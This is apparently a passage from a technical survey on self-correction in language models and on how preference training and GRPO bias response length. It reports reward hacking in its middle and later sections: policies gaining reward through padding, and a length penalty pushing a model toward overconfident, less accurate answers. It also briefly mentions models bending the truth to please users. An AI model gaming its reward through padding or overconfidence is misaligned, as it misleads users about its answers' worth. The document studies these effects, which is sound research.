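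### Returning to the question after a push off topic

In the experiments above, researchers pushed a model to reject its answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) instead pushed models off topic to see whether they would return to it. They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. At every token, they boosted a *feature* unrelated to the question. A feature is a direction in the hidden state that often corresponds to a recognisable subject.

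In one case, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The boost stayed on throughout, and the new explanation included a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics.

Such recoveries were rare. McKenzie and colleagues set the strength of each boost so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Llama 3.3 70B openly started again in 7.4% of its replies, and its last attempt was better than its first in about half of those, or 3.8% of all its replies. The four smaller models openly started again in at most 1.2% of theirs. Without a boost, the models never started again in 7,892 replies. These figures exclude replies that drifted back to the subject without saying so. The 70B model's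 restart rate rose to 31.7% when the prompt included an instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic.

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features involved in the recovery. They found 26 whose activity differed between replies paired with their own questions and replies paired with the wrong ones. In 146 replies where the model recovered, these features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in replies that needed no correction. Their activity began to fall shortly before the model wrote its correction but remained at about twice the normal level afterwards. The activity of other features, whose labels mention apologies or mistakes, rose as the correction approached and peaked just after it began.

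The evidence only partly supports the idea that the 26 features signal off-topic text. Switching them off cut restarts only from 7.4% to 5.5%, although switching off random features of similar activity did not reduce restarts. About half of the 26 were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, and switching off only those more active on relevant text also reduced recoveries.

The model may not need an alarm to correct itself. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies and used them as the opening of the same model's reply, without the boost. The model openly corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the boosted model on the same questions. About 95% of its corrections led to a better answer, compared with about half under the boost. The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, though it usually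 doesn't.

It is harder to explain why the model's writing is more relevant after it corrects itself. With the boost on, its writing scored 8.7 for relevance with no helpful text before it, 30.4 after a clean, relevant passage, and 54.5 after its own correction. Perhaps a passage that explicitly rejects the wrong subject steers the next tokens better than one that is merely relevant, but McKenzie and colleagues could not settle the question.

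### Errors in the model's own reply

A model often corrects an error only after someone else objects. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to calculate the weight of a box with other boxes nested inside it. It left box K out of the weight of box L, which contains it, and gave a total of 80 pounds. When the user asked it to check its first line against the problem, sentence by sentence, it wrote that box L contains box K but still confirmed its original weight for box L. When the user said the answer was wrong, it recalculated and reached the correct total of 120 pounds.

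*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this kind of weakness a "self-correction blind spot". The examples here don't show that models are more lenient with their own errors. When Yang and Jia asked about Clinton's birthplace separately, the question no longer came with the model's earlier answer, so that answer could not affect the new one. In the exchange about the boxes, the user told the model that its answer was wrong, which was new information. Testing whether authorship itself matters requires showing a model the same error once in its own reply and once in a user's message.

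### Where correction phrases come from

A model will write "wait, that's not right" only if training has made the phrase reasonably probable at that point. Ye and colleagues suspect that ordinary text contains few such corrections, because people who notice a mistake in an article delete it before publishing. Transcripts and forum threads are exceptions. Ye and colleagues made their own data and did not measure how common corrections are in real training data.

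The experiments used school-style problems with questions and solutions written by a program. Each sentence of a solution defines one quantity, for example the number of backpacks in a film studio, and calculates it from earlier ones. The typical mistake is to start defining a quantity before calculating the numbers it depends on.

Models trained only on flawless solutions already showed signs of detecting their mistakes. Right after the model named a quantity, a probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether that quantity was ready to calculate. When the model had just made its first mistake, the probe showed that the quantity was not ready about 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues call this pattern "regretful", but the model had never seen a correction and so had not learned to write one.

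They first tried deleting any sentence the probe flagged and letting the model write it again, up to ten times per solution. Then they trained new models from scratch on solutions with deliberate mistakes. In these solutions, a sentence could begin with the wrong quantity, followed by a symbol that means "go back" and then the right quantity. The table gives results for problems that need 23 operations. The training problems needed at most 15.

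| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Training on flawless solutions | 78% |
| The same model, deleting sentences flagged by the probe | 80% |
| The same model, deleting sentences flagged by a perfect detector | 88% |
| Training on solutions with mistakes and corrections | 94% |

The comparison is fair to the model trained on flawless data, since every model trained on the same number of tokens. The corrected solutions were longer, so the model trained on them saw fewer problems. Surprisingly, it beat even the perfect detector. A model that deletes a sentence has to rely on a new random sample, while one trained on corrections can learn what to write after a mistake.

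The model that reached 94% accuracy was trained on solutions with an average of one false start per sentence, but it made only about 2.3 false starts in each correct solution to these problems. Ye and colleagues also tried excluding the wrong quantities from the training objective, so that the model learned the corrections but not the mistakes. Accuracy was about the same at 93%, and false starts dropped to 0.3 per correct solution. They conclude that this step is unnecessary, which is reasonable if only accuracy counts, but a reader who has to follow the solution would much prefer the model with fewer false starts.

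Models were harder to teach to correct themselves after their initial training. When Ye and colleagues took a model trained on flawless solutions and adjusted a limited set of its parameters, accuracy barely improved, though retraining all the parameters on enough corrections did work. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on replies that go off topic and then recover. With more of these examples, the model restarted its answers more often under a boost, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. Yang and Jia's fine-tuning succeeded, but their model only had to state that an answer was wrong. Training a model to announce a mistake is apparently easier than training it to fix one, and a developer who rewards the announcement may get replies that reverse themselves without improving.

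The phrases do not depend on reinforcement learning. Llama 3.3 70B wrote them although its developers had not trained it as a reasoning model. Researchers also found in 2025 that base models write "wait" before any reinforcement learning. Methods such as GRPO can make the habit more common without having to create it. The experiment by Ye and colleagues shows that a model can learn to correct itself from pretraining data alone. But the experiment can't show which texts taught real models to write "wait", because its problems were artificial and each correction was a single symbol.

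### The seahorse emoji

A model that reverses a wrong answer can usually replace it with a right one, but there is no correct emoji to write when a user asks for a seahorse. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character and emoji, has no seahorse, and a proposal to add one failed in 2018. In 2025, users found that GPT-5, Claude and other models nevertheless replied as if the emoji existed. Theia Vogel suggests that models may have picked up this belief from the many people who share it, or inferred it from the other sea animals in Unicode, as a person might (*Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, quoted in the blog post *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, duncan.dev, 2025).

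*Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces Brian Huang's explanation of how a model writes the wrong emoji. To write a token, a model builds a vector that resembles the one for that token, and its output layer then scores every token in the vocabulary by how well it matches. For a seahorse emoji, the model builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". Nothing in the vocabulary matches exactly, so a near neighbour such as a fish or a horse gets the highest score. The model can read the wrong emoji only after writing it. If it then rejects the emoji and tries again, it is still trying to write an emoji that doesn't exist, so it gets another neighbour.

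Artificial Analysis' *Seahorse* collects eight replies to the request "Show me a seahorse emoji". Three correctly explain that there isn't one. Four assume that it exists, and three of those give a wrong emoji or code, including the codes for a deer and a dodo. The remaining reply opens with "Here is the seahorse emoji", offers a horse and a unicorn, and adds that this is not right. It then lists dozens of other emojis, including a shark, a jellyfish and a kangaroo, rejecting many of them as it goes.

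The three correct replies show that the loop is avoidable. Huang's account explains why a model that sets out to write the emoji fails to produce it, but a model doesn't have to try. The looping reply committed to the emoji in its first sentence, much like the replies that began with a wrong "Yes" or "No". The news site Futurism blames a willingness to bend the truth to satisfy the user. That may help explain why a model promises the emoji, but it poorly explains why a reply would keep telling the user it has failed.

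These replies date from 2025 and are too few to show how common the loop was then, let alone how models behave in late 2026. A small test called seahorse-bench, which covers models such as Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Max, distinguishes several outcomes that a simple count of wrong answers would combine. Among other things, it checks whether a model first suggests that the emoji exists, whether it insists on this more than once, and whether it concludes that the emoji exists but says it cannot find it.

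The long reply in the Artificial Analysis collection would still be difficult to score. Well into its search, the model states that there is no seahorse emoji and offers a crab instead. The reply could reasonably have ended there, but the model continued and, several attempts later, presented a seal.

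## How training on preferences rewards longer answers

When people compare two answers to the same question, they choose the longer one somewhat more often. Preference training can turn this mild tendency into a strong one. A language model rewarded for pleasing raters can get some of that reward just by writing more, and the extra text may be padding.

### From a rater's choice to a padded answer

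A *preference pair* contains a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the response a rater chose. From thousands of these pairs, the reward model learns to give every response *y* to a prompt *x* a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

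The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, but the labels don't include the raters' reasons. If longer responses win more often, adding points for length makes those choices more probable, even if the raters chose the responses for other reasons.

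When developers then train the language model to score highly, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, because text that is very unlike normal writing can get a high score by accident. The quantity they maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL measures how far apart their probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

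$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. When $\beta$ is small, a small difference in reward makes a large difference to what the model writes.

In the opening example, which asks for an `average` function, the padded response is the whole reply, and a concise one gives only the version that handles empty lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model gives the concise response half a point more for quality but also adds 0.008 points per token to either response.

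| | Concise response | Padded response |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 40 | 140 |
| Points for quality | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Points for length | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Total reward | 2.32 | 2.62 |

The padded response wins by 0.3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means a rater would prefer it only 57% of the time. But if the starting model wrote the padded response 10% of the time and the concise one 90% of the time, the optimal model with $\beta$ at 0.1 writes the padded one 69% of the time. Without the points for length, that figure would be less than 0.1%.

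### What reward models learn from the pairs

The preference for longer answers is modest in real data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer won in three datasets. It won 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, which contains human judgments of long answers to open questions, and 59.6% in Stack, which ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes. It won 63.1% in RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model wrote both responses, one of them after being instructed, for example, to be unhelpful. Only WebGPT's labels come from people hired to compare answers.

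Later work gives similar figures. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that the preferred response was the longer one in about 60% of their test pairs, which came from the OpenAssistant project. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also describes the bias as consistent but modest and reports that length alone cannot separate preferred from rejected responses.

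Even a modest bias toward length is enough to make answers longer, though. If a reward model's only input were which WebGPT answer was longer, it would fit the data best by scoring the longer one 0.23 points higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best solution would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about ten. Real training does not reach that solution, but it pushes in the same direction.

Reward models also rely on length more than the raters' choices would suggest. When Singhal and colleagues scored sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for Stack, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. They then tracked individual pairs through training and found that, for most pairs, the reward model never learned to score the two responses very differently. In most of the pairs it did separate confidently,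 the preferred response was the longer one. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer response. Using length gets some pairs right and is easier than judging quality.

Cai and colleagues tested whether reward models use the question at all. They replaced each prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with a prompt from another pair, and left the responses unchanged. This hardly changed accuracy, which for one small model was 63.9% with the real prompts, 64.1% with the empty ones and 64.4% with the wrong ones. Across six reward models, at least 85% of the preferences stayed the same. Fluency or tone, which a reader can also judge without the question, could explain some of this, but the scores also rose steadily with length. These reward models were weak, with accuracies between 56% and 64%, so the result may not hold for better ones.

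### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues mainly wanted to know what a language model learns from such a reward. They trained fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was then the standard reinforcement learning method for this step. Responses became longer on all three datasets, and rewards rose.

To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, they sorted responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide. They compared rewards before and after training within each bin, then averaged the gains, giving more weight to bins with more responses. If a model writes better answers, its rewards should rise even among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 points, and the average gain within bins was 0.02.

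They also replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignores content completely:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the response has exactly *L* tokens, where *L* is 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. Simulated raters built on OpenAI models then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
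|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |

The shares are approximate. On WebGPT, training made responses so much longer that few length bins contained responses from both models. With a stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose, but only to 15%. On Stack, the starting model's responses were already close to the length limit, so length could not contribute much.

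The win rates with the length-only reward are harder to interpret, because the simulated raters did not simply prefer longer answers. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while responses from the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model reached the target length by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

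In the study, these learned rewards were therefore hardly more useful than a token count, though some of the added text may not have been padding.

### The cost of balancing the data

An obvious remedy is to balance the preference pairs by length. If the winner is 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it is 20 tokens shorter, one can discard the surplus. Singhal and colleagues did this for every length difference and trained new reward models.

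| Dataset | Accuracy before balancing | Accuracy after | Correlation with length before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Some of the lost accuracy did not come from judging quality. The test pairs also favour longer responses, so a biased reward model gets some of them right by preferring length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own test set, in which the longer response wins 58% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model is barely better than chance, so the data offered little to learn from other than length. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy by seven points and hardly reduced the correlation with length.

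The language models trained on the balanced rewards had mixed results. On Stack, the new model's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated raters preferred them to the ordinary PPO model's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the model trained on balanced data won only 44% of its comparisons.

In another change to the data, Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which the losing response was a good answer to a different prompt. This cut the correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 and left accuracy the same or slightly higher. A reward model can't rank such pairs well unless it uses the prompt, and Cai and colleagues found that their models failed to do so.

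### Reward models in 2026

Developers have since curated their preference data to reduce length bias, and some newer reward models now err in the other direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models near the top of the public rankings and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics questions, averaging 171 and 184 words, and then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one has been expanded.

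None of the five models did. The older model could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of normal length but usually preferred the correct one once it was padded, which is the classic bias toward longer answers. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher. Lowering a score for padding would be reasonable, but a wrong result is a worse fault. Padding may also have introduced errors into a few solutions, which would explain part of the drop.

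Whether a newer reward model favours longer or shorter answers depends on the model and the task. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, the highest-ranked of the five still tended to score longer responses higher, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older model. These figures pool responses to different prompts, so they may partly reflect prompts that call for long, good answers. When Fein and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation across the five models was only 0.10.

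Fein and colleagues also propose a correction that requires no retraining. With the same kind of averaging that Yang and Jia used, they find the direction in the hidden state that separates padded solutions from concise ones, and scale it to a vector *p* of length 1. They then remove this direction from the reward model's hidden state *h* before it produces a score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The correction narrowed the gap between padded and concise solutions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When choosing the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics questions, the corrected reward models picked a correct one 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%. The method can reduce length bias in either direction, but it improves the choice of answers only a little.

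### What else changes when developers penalize length

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and subtract points for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with Llama 3.2 3B and one of the recent reward models. They trained with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question, and used a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens.

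With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on a multiple-choice exam did not change. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects.

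Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. In their account, the model could no longer gain reward through length, so training pushed it towards other features that the reward model overvalues. Confidence is plausibly one of these features. Expressing doubt takes extra words, and Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer beginning with "I'm not entirely sure".

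The experiment clearly shows that the penalty did damage. It is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. A strong penalty might also have led the model to drop useful text it would have written before its answer. Flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment, although it could have, since Lamparth and colleagues found in separate data that responses taking the user's side in a personal dispute were about 125 characters shorter than others.

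They also prove that a fixed set of test responses cannot reveal this kind of failure, even if the testers know the true quality of every response, because the outcome depends on what the language model writes after training. The same corrected reward can help one starting model and harm another. A developer therefore has to train a model on the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to choose among a model's responses, and then check for side effects. None of the 30 published works on reward bias that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution.

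They then retested an earlier method that estimates how much of each score is due to length and subtracts that amount. Across a mixed set of prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four recent reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Correlations within a prompt matter more in training because the language model can change only its response, not the prompt.

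### Correcting the pairs, the score or the prompt

Other corrections try to teach the reward model how much length should count. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) do this by changing the preference pairs. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite responses in two ways. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding filler or by repeating or removing sentences. Others kept the length but made the content worse. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of the rewrites that changed only length reversed the reward model's preference between the two responses.

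This happened in 47% of 49,861 pairs. Kim and colleagues had selected pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so the figure does not apply to preference data in general. They then trained reward models on the rewrites that had reversed a preference and on the degraded responses of equal length. A language model trained with the new reward wrote responses a little over half as long as those of a model trained with the old one. It won 33% of comparisons against a reference model, while the model trained with the old reward won 28%.

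However, the new reward model picked the better of two responses only 51% of the time on a general test, about as often as chance. When people had preferred a clearly shorter response, it agreed with them 49% of the time, compared with 25% for the original reward model. The language model's improvement may therefore come more from removing a harmful push towards length than from judging quality better.

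Zhao and colleagues change how the reward model scores responses. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a very small second model that sees only the length of a response and tries to predict its reward. The resulting curve shows how reward depends on length. In the last stage, they train the reward model to fit the raters' choices while keeping its scores *r* uncorrelated with the second model's predictions $\hat r$:

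$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley-Terry}} + \left|\rho(r, \hat r)\right|$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation. The two models take turns to train, so the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

In this dataset, reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, with a slight decline in some cases. This is a problem for any penalty that subtracts the same amount for every token, because the penalty keeps growing long after the bonus for length has stopped. With the fitted curve, accuracy fell from 81% to 74% on pairs in which raters preferred the longer response and rose from 57% to 66% on the others, so overall accuracy barely changed. The conversations in this dataset are short, and the curve might flatten at a different length for longer answers.

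The method of Cai and colleagues leaves the response alone and changes the prompt. Suppose the preferred response to a question is 120 words long. They add a second version of the prompt that asks for at most 80 words, and train the reward model to give the response a higher score with the original prompt than with the limited one. For a rejected response, they add a limit that it does meet, and the version with the limit should score higher. The Bradley-Terry formula now compares two prompts for one response:

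$$P(x \succ x_{\text{limit}} \mid y) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x_{\text{limit}},y)}}$$

Because the response is the same on both sides, the reward model can't choose by length alone and has to compare the length with what the user asked for. On test pairs that Cai and colleagues had rewritten to balance length, the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 56% to 72%. An earlier method called ODIN, which scores length and quality separately, reached 61%. The new method roughly doubles the number of training pairs. It also needs both kinds of added pair, since accuracy fell back to about 50% to 60% with only one kind.

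### When a longer answer is better

All these methods assume that length should count for little or nothing unless the user asks for it. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object that the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want plenty of detail, but someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a direct answer. They report that the correlation between human ratings and length varies across online forums on subjects such as cooking and legal advice. If they are right, a correction that treats all questions alike would remove some of what raters rightly value.

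Bu and colleagues tested this on WebGPT. Balancing the data reduced errors on the questions they call length-neutral from 64% to 37%, but raised errors on those they call length-sensitive from 19% to 44%. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 59%. Their own method, which scores length and quality separately and then uses the prompt to decide how much length should count, reached 63% accuracy. GPT-4o preferred the language model trained with this method in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary model in 28%. The first model's answers were about 13% shorter.

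The split between types of question is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, not by reading the questions. A reward model that always scores the longer response higher will do well on pairs where the longer response was preferred, whether or not the question called for detail. The rise in overall accuracy is better support for their method, though it was only one percentage point.

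The objection still holds for human choices, since a longer answer often does contain more and a rater who prefers it may be right. But it cannot explain why a reward model in the experiment by Kim and colleagues rewarded padding, reversing its preference after a rewrite that only added filler or repeated a sentence.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model that a developer could correct. It relies on the formula for the best solution given earlier, which one can rearrange to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities:

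$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two responses. With $y_w$ as the preferred response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

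where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so longer responses have more terms in the sum.

Accounts differ on whether summing log-probabilities over tokens makes answers longer or shorter. Some researchers treat the sum as a cause of verbosity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a variant called SimPO, which divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, as a way to address verbosity. The opposing argument is that log-probabilities are negative, so every extra token lowers the total. If the average is −1 per token, a response of 200 tokens scores −200 and one of 50 tokens scores −50, which strongly favours the short one.

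This second argument applies to raw log-probabilities, but DPO measures changes from the starting model. The two models are identical when training begins, so every response scores zero. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of each token by 0.05. The long response gains 10 points and the short one gains 2.5, before multiplying by $\beta$. Small changes to the long response's many tokens can therefore satisfy the objective quickly, by raising its score if it is preferred or lowering it if it is rejected. By this reasoning, summing over tokens does not inherently favour long or short answers, but amplifies whichever the labels favour. Since preferred responses are longer on average, the result would usually be longer answers.

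An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this account. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary DPO on 8,000 pairs, but used a reward model to pick the better response in each pair. The trained model's answers averaged 254 tokens when the labels came from an ordinary reward model and 174 when they came from the corrected one. The objective was the same both times, so the labels caused the difference. Isolating the effect of summing would require training on the same pairs once with sums and once with averages.

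Adding a length term to the DPO objective has had mixed results. Cai and colleagues tested one such method, R-DPO, on four models. Compared with plain DPO, it shortened the answers of two chat models by 10% and 13% but lengthened those of two base models by 13% and 7%. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) also reports only limited reductions from R-DPO and from a simple length penalty when training alternates with collecting new preferences. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can also make answers longer without any preference data, but through a different mechanism.

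### Length bias in automated judges

Developers often use a language model in place of human raters, both to label preference pairs and to compare finished models. If the judging model is biased towards long answers, training can reward padding, and the comparison can then count that padding as an improvement.

AlpacaEval, a widely used comparison of this kind, therefore also reports a win rate adjusted for length. In Kim and colleagues' results, the language model trained with the ordinary reward won 28.5% of its comparisons before the adjustment and 19.0% after it. The model trained with the corrected reward gave much shorter answers, and its win rate rose from 32.6% to 37.2%. The adjustment widened the gap between the two models from about four percentage points to about 18.

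Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length influences automated judges by changing how much information a response contains. They propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so that neither gains an advantage from being longer. This comparison can show which answer uses its length better, but not whether the question needed an answer that long.

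## How reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes response length

A program that checks a final number against the known result does not measure the length of the answer. Models still tend to write longer responses as they train on such checks. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave both models 500 competition mathematics questions. The base model's correct responses averaged 621 characters, and R1-Zero's averaged 4,965.

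Many researchers read the growth in response length during this training as a sign that the model had learned to reason more carefully. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that some of it may come from the training formula, which penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. Length that comes from the formula is not worth having, unlike extra working that leads to more right answers. The lengths in these experiments include both the working and the final answer, so a longer response does not necessarily mean more padding in the part the user reads.

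### When longer responses are right more often

Suppose half of a model's responses to a question are short and half are long, and 40% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones are right. A program that rewards right answers will reward the long responses more often, so training will make them more common even if nobody prefers longer responses.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, call this a reward-driven change in length. They trained the same model, which reads images and text, with the same formula on two sets of questions, and the questions determined whether its responses became shorter or longer. Training on a mixed set about science, charts and diagrams made them much shorter, while adding about 17,000 mathematics questions that need more working made them longer.

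Developers can also make the reward depend on response length. In their text experiments, Liu, Yin and colleagues allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. A correct answer earned 1 point, and any response that ran into the last 4,096 tokens lost up to 0.3 points. This penalty discourages only extremely long responses, so a model loses no points for using 20,000 tokens where 2,000 would do.

### How GRPO turns results into an update

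Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the method DeepSeek used for its R1 models, and many others have adopted it. For each question *x*, the model writes a group of *G* responses, $y_1$ to $y_G$. The program gives each response a reward $R_i$, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *advantage* of a response is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

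Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If four of eight responses are right, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so right responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If only two are right, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the question contributes nothing to training because the rewards don't differ.

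Training then adjusts the model to increase a quantity that Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, define in a form equivalent to this:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M_1 + \dots + M_G}{G}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $M_i$ is the average of a term $m_{i,t}$ over the tokens of response *i*:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} m_{i,t}, \qquad m_{i,t} = \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\right)$$

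The number of tokens in response *i* is $|y_i|$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the model's current probability for token *t* with the probability at the time it wrote the response:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

This ratio starts at 1. Training can increase *J* by raising the ratio for tokens in right responses and lowering it for tokens in wrong ones. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, often 0.8 and 1.2, so moving a token's probability further in one update does not increase *J*. The last term of *J* is the penalty used in preference training for moving away from the starting model. Liu, Chen and colleagues leave it out because a program that checks answers does not need the protection that a learned reward model does.

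Every token in a response has the same advantage. If a correct solution restates the question twice, training reinforces the restatements as strongly as the decisive step. This effect should mostly cancel out over many responses if restatements are equally common in wrong solutions.

### The weight of a single token

The length effect comes from the factor $1/|y_i|$, which averages over the tokens of each response before the formula averages over responses. Leaving aside the division by *G*, which is the same for all responses, each token has a weight equal to the advantage divided by the length:

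| Response | Advantage | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Right | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |

Suppose a model makes a mistake in its first line that guarantees a wrong answer, and it can then stop at 100 tokens or continue to 1,000. When it stops at 100, training lowers the probability of that choice with a weight of 0.01. When it continues, the weight is only 0.001. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so continuing becomes more likely. If the weights were equal, the two effects would cancel out on average and the probabilities would stay the same.

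The effect reverses if the response is already certain to be correct. Ending early then gets ten times as much reinforcement, so the model learns to be brief. GRPO's averaging therefore favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in March 2025. They also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, and found that all five divide by response length, although the published PPO formula does not. Projects that replicated R1-Zero with PPO therefore had the same bias, so their growing responses are not independent evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models to reason at length. The researchers suspect the practice of dividing by length comes from pretraining, where developers pack text into sequences of equal length and the division does not change the sequences' relative weight.

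### Dr. GRPO

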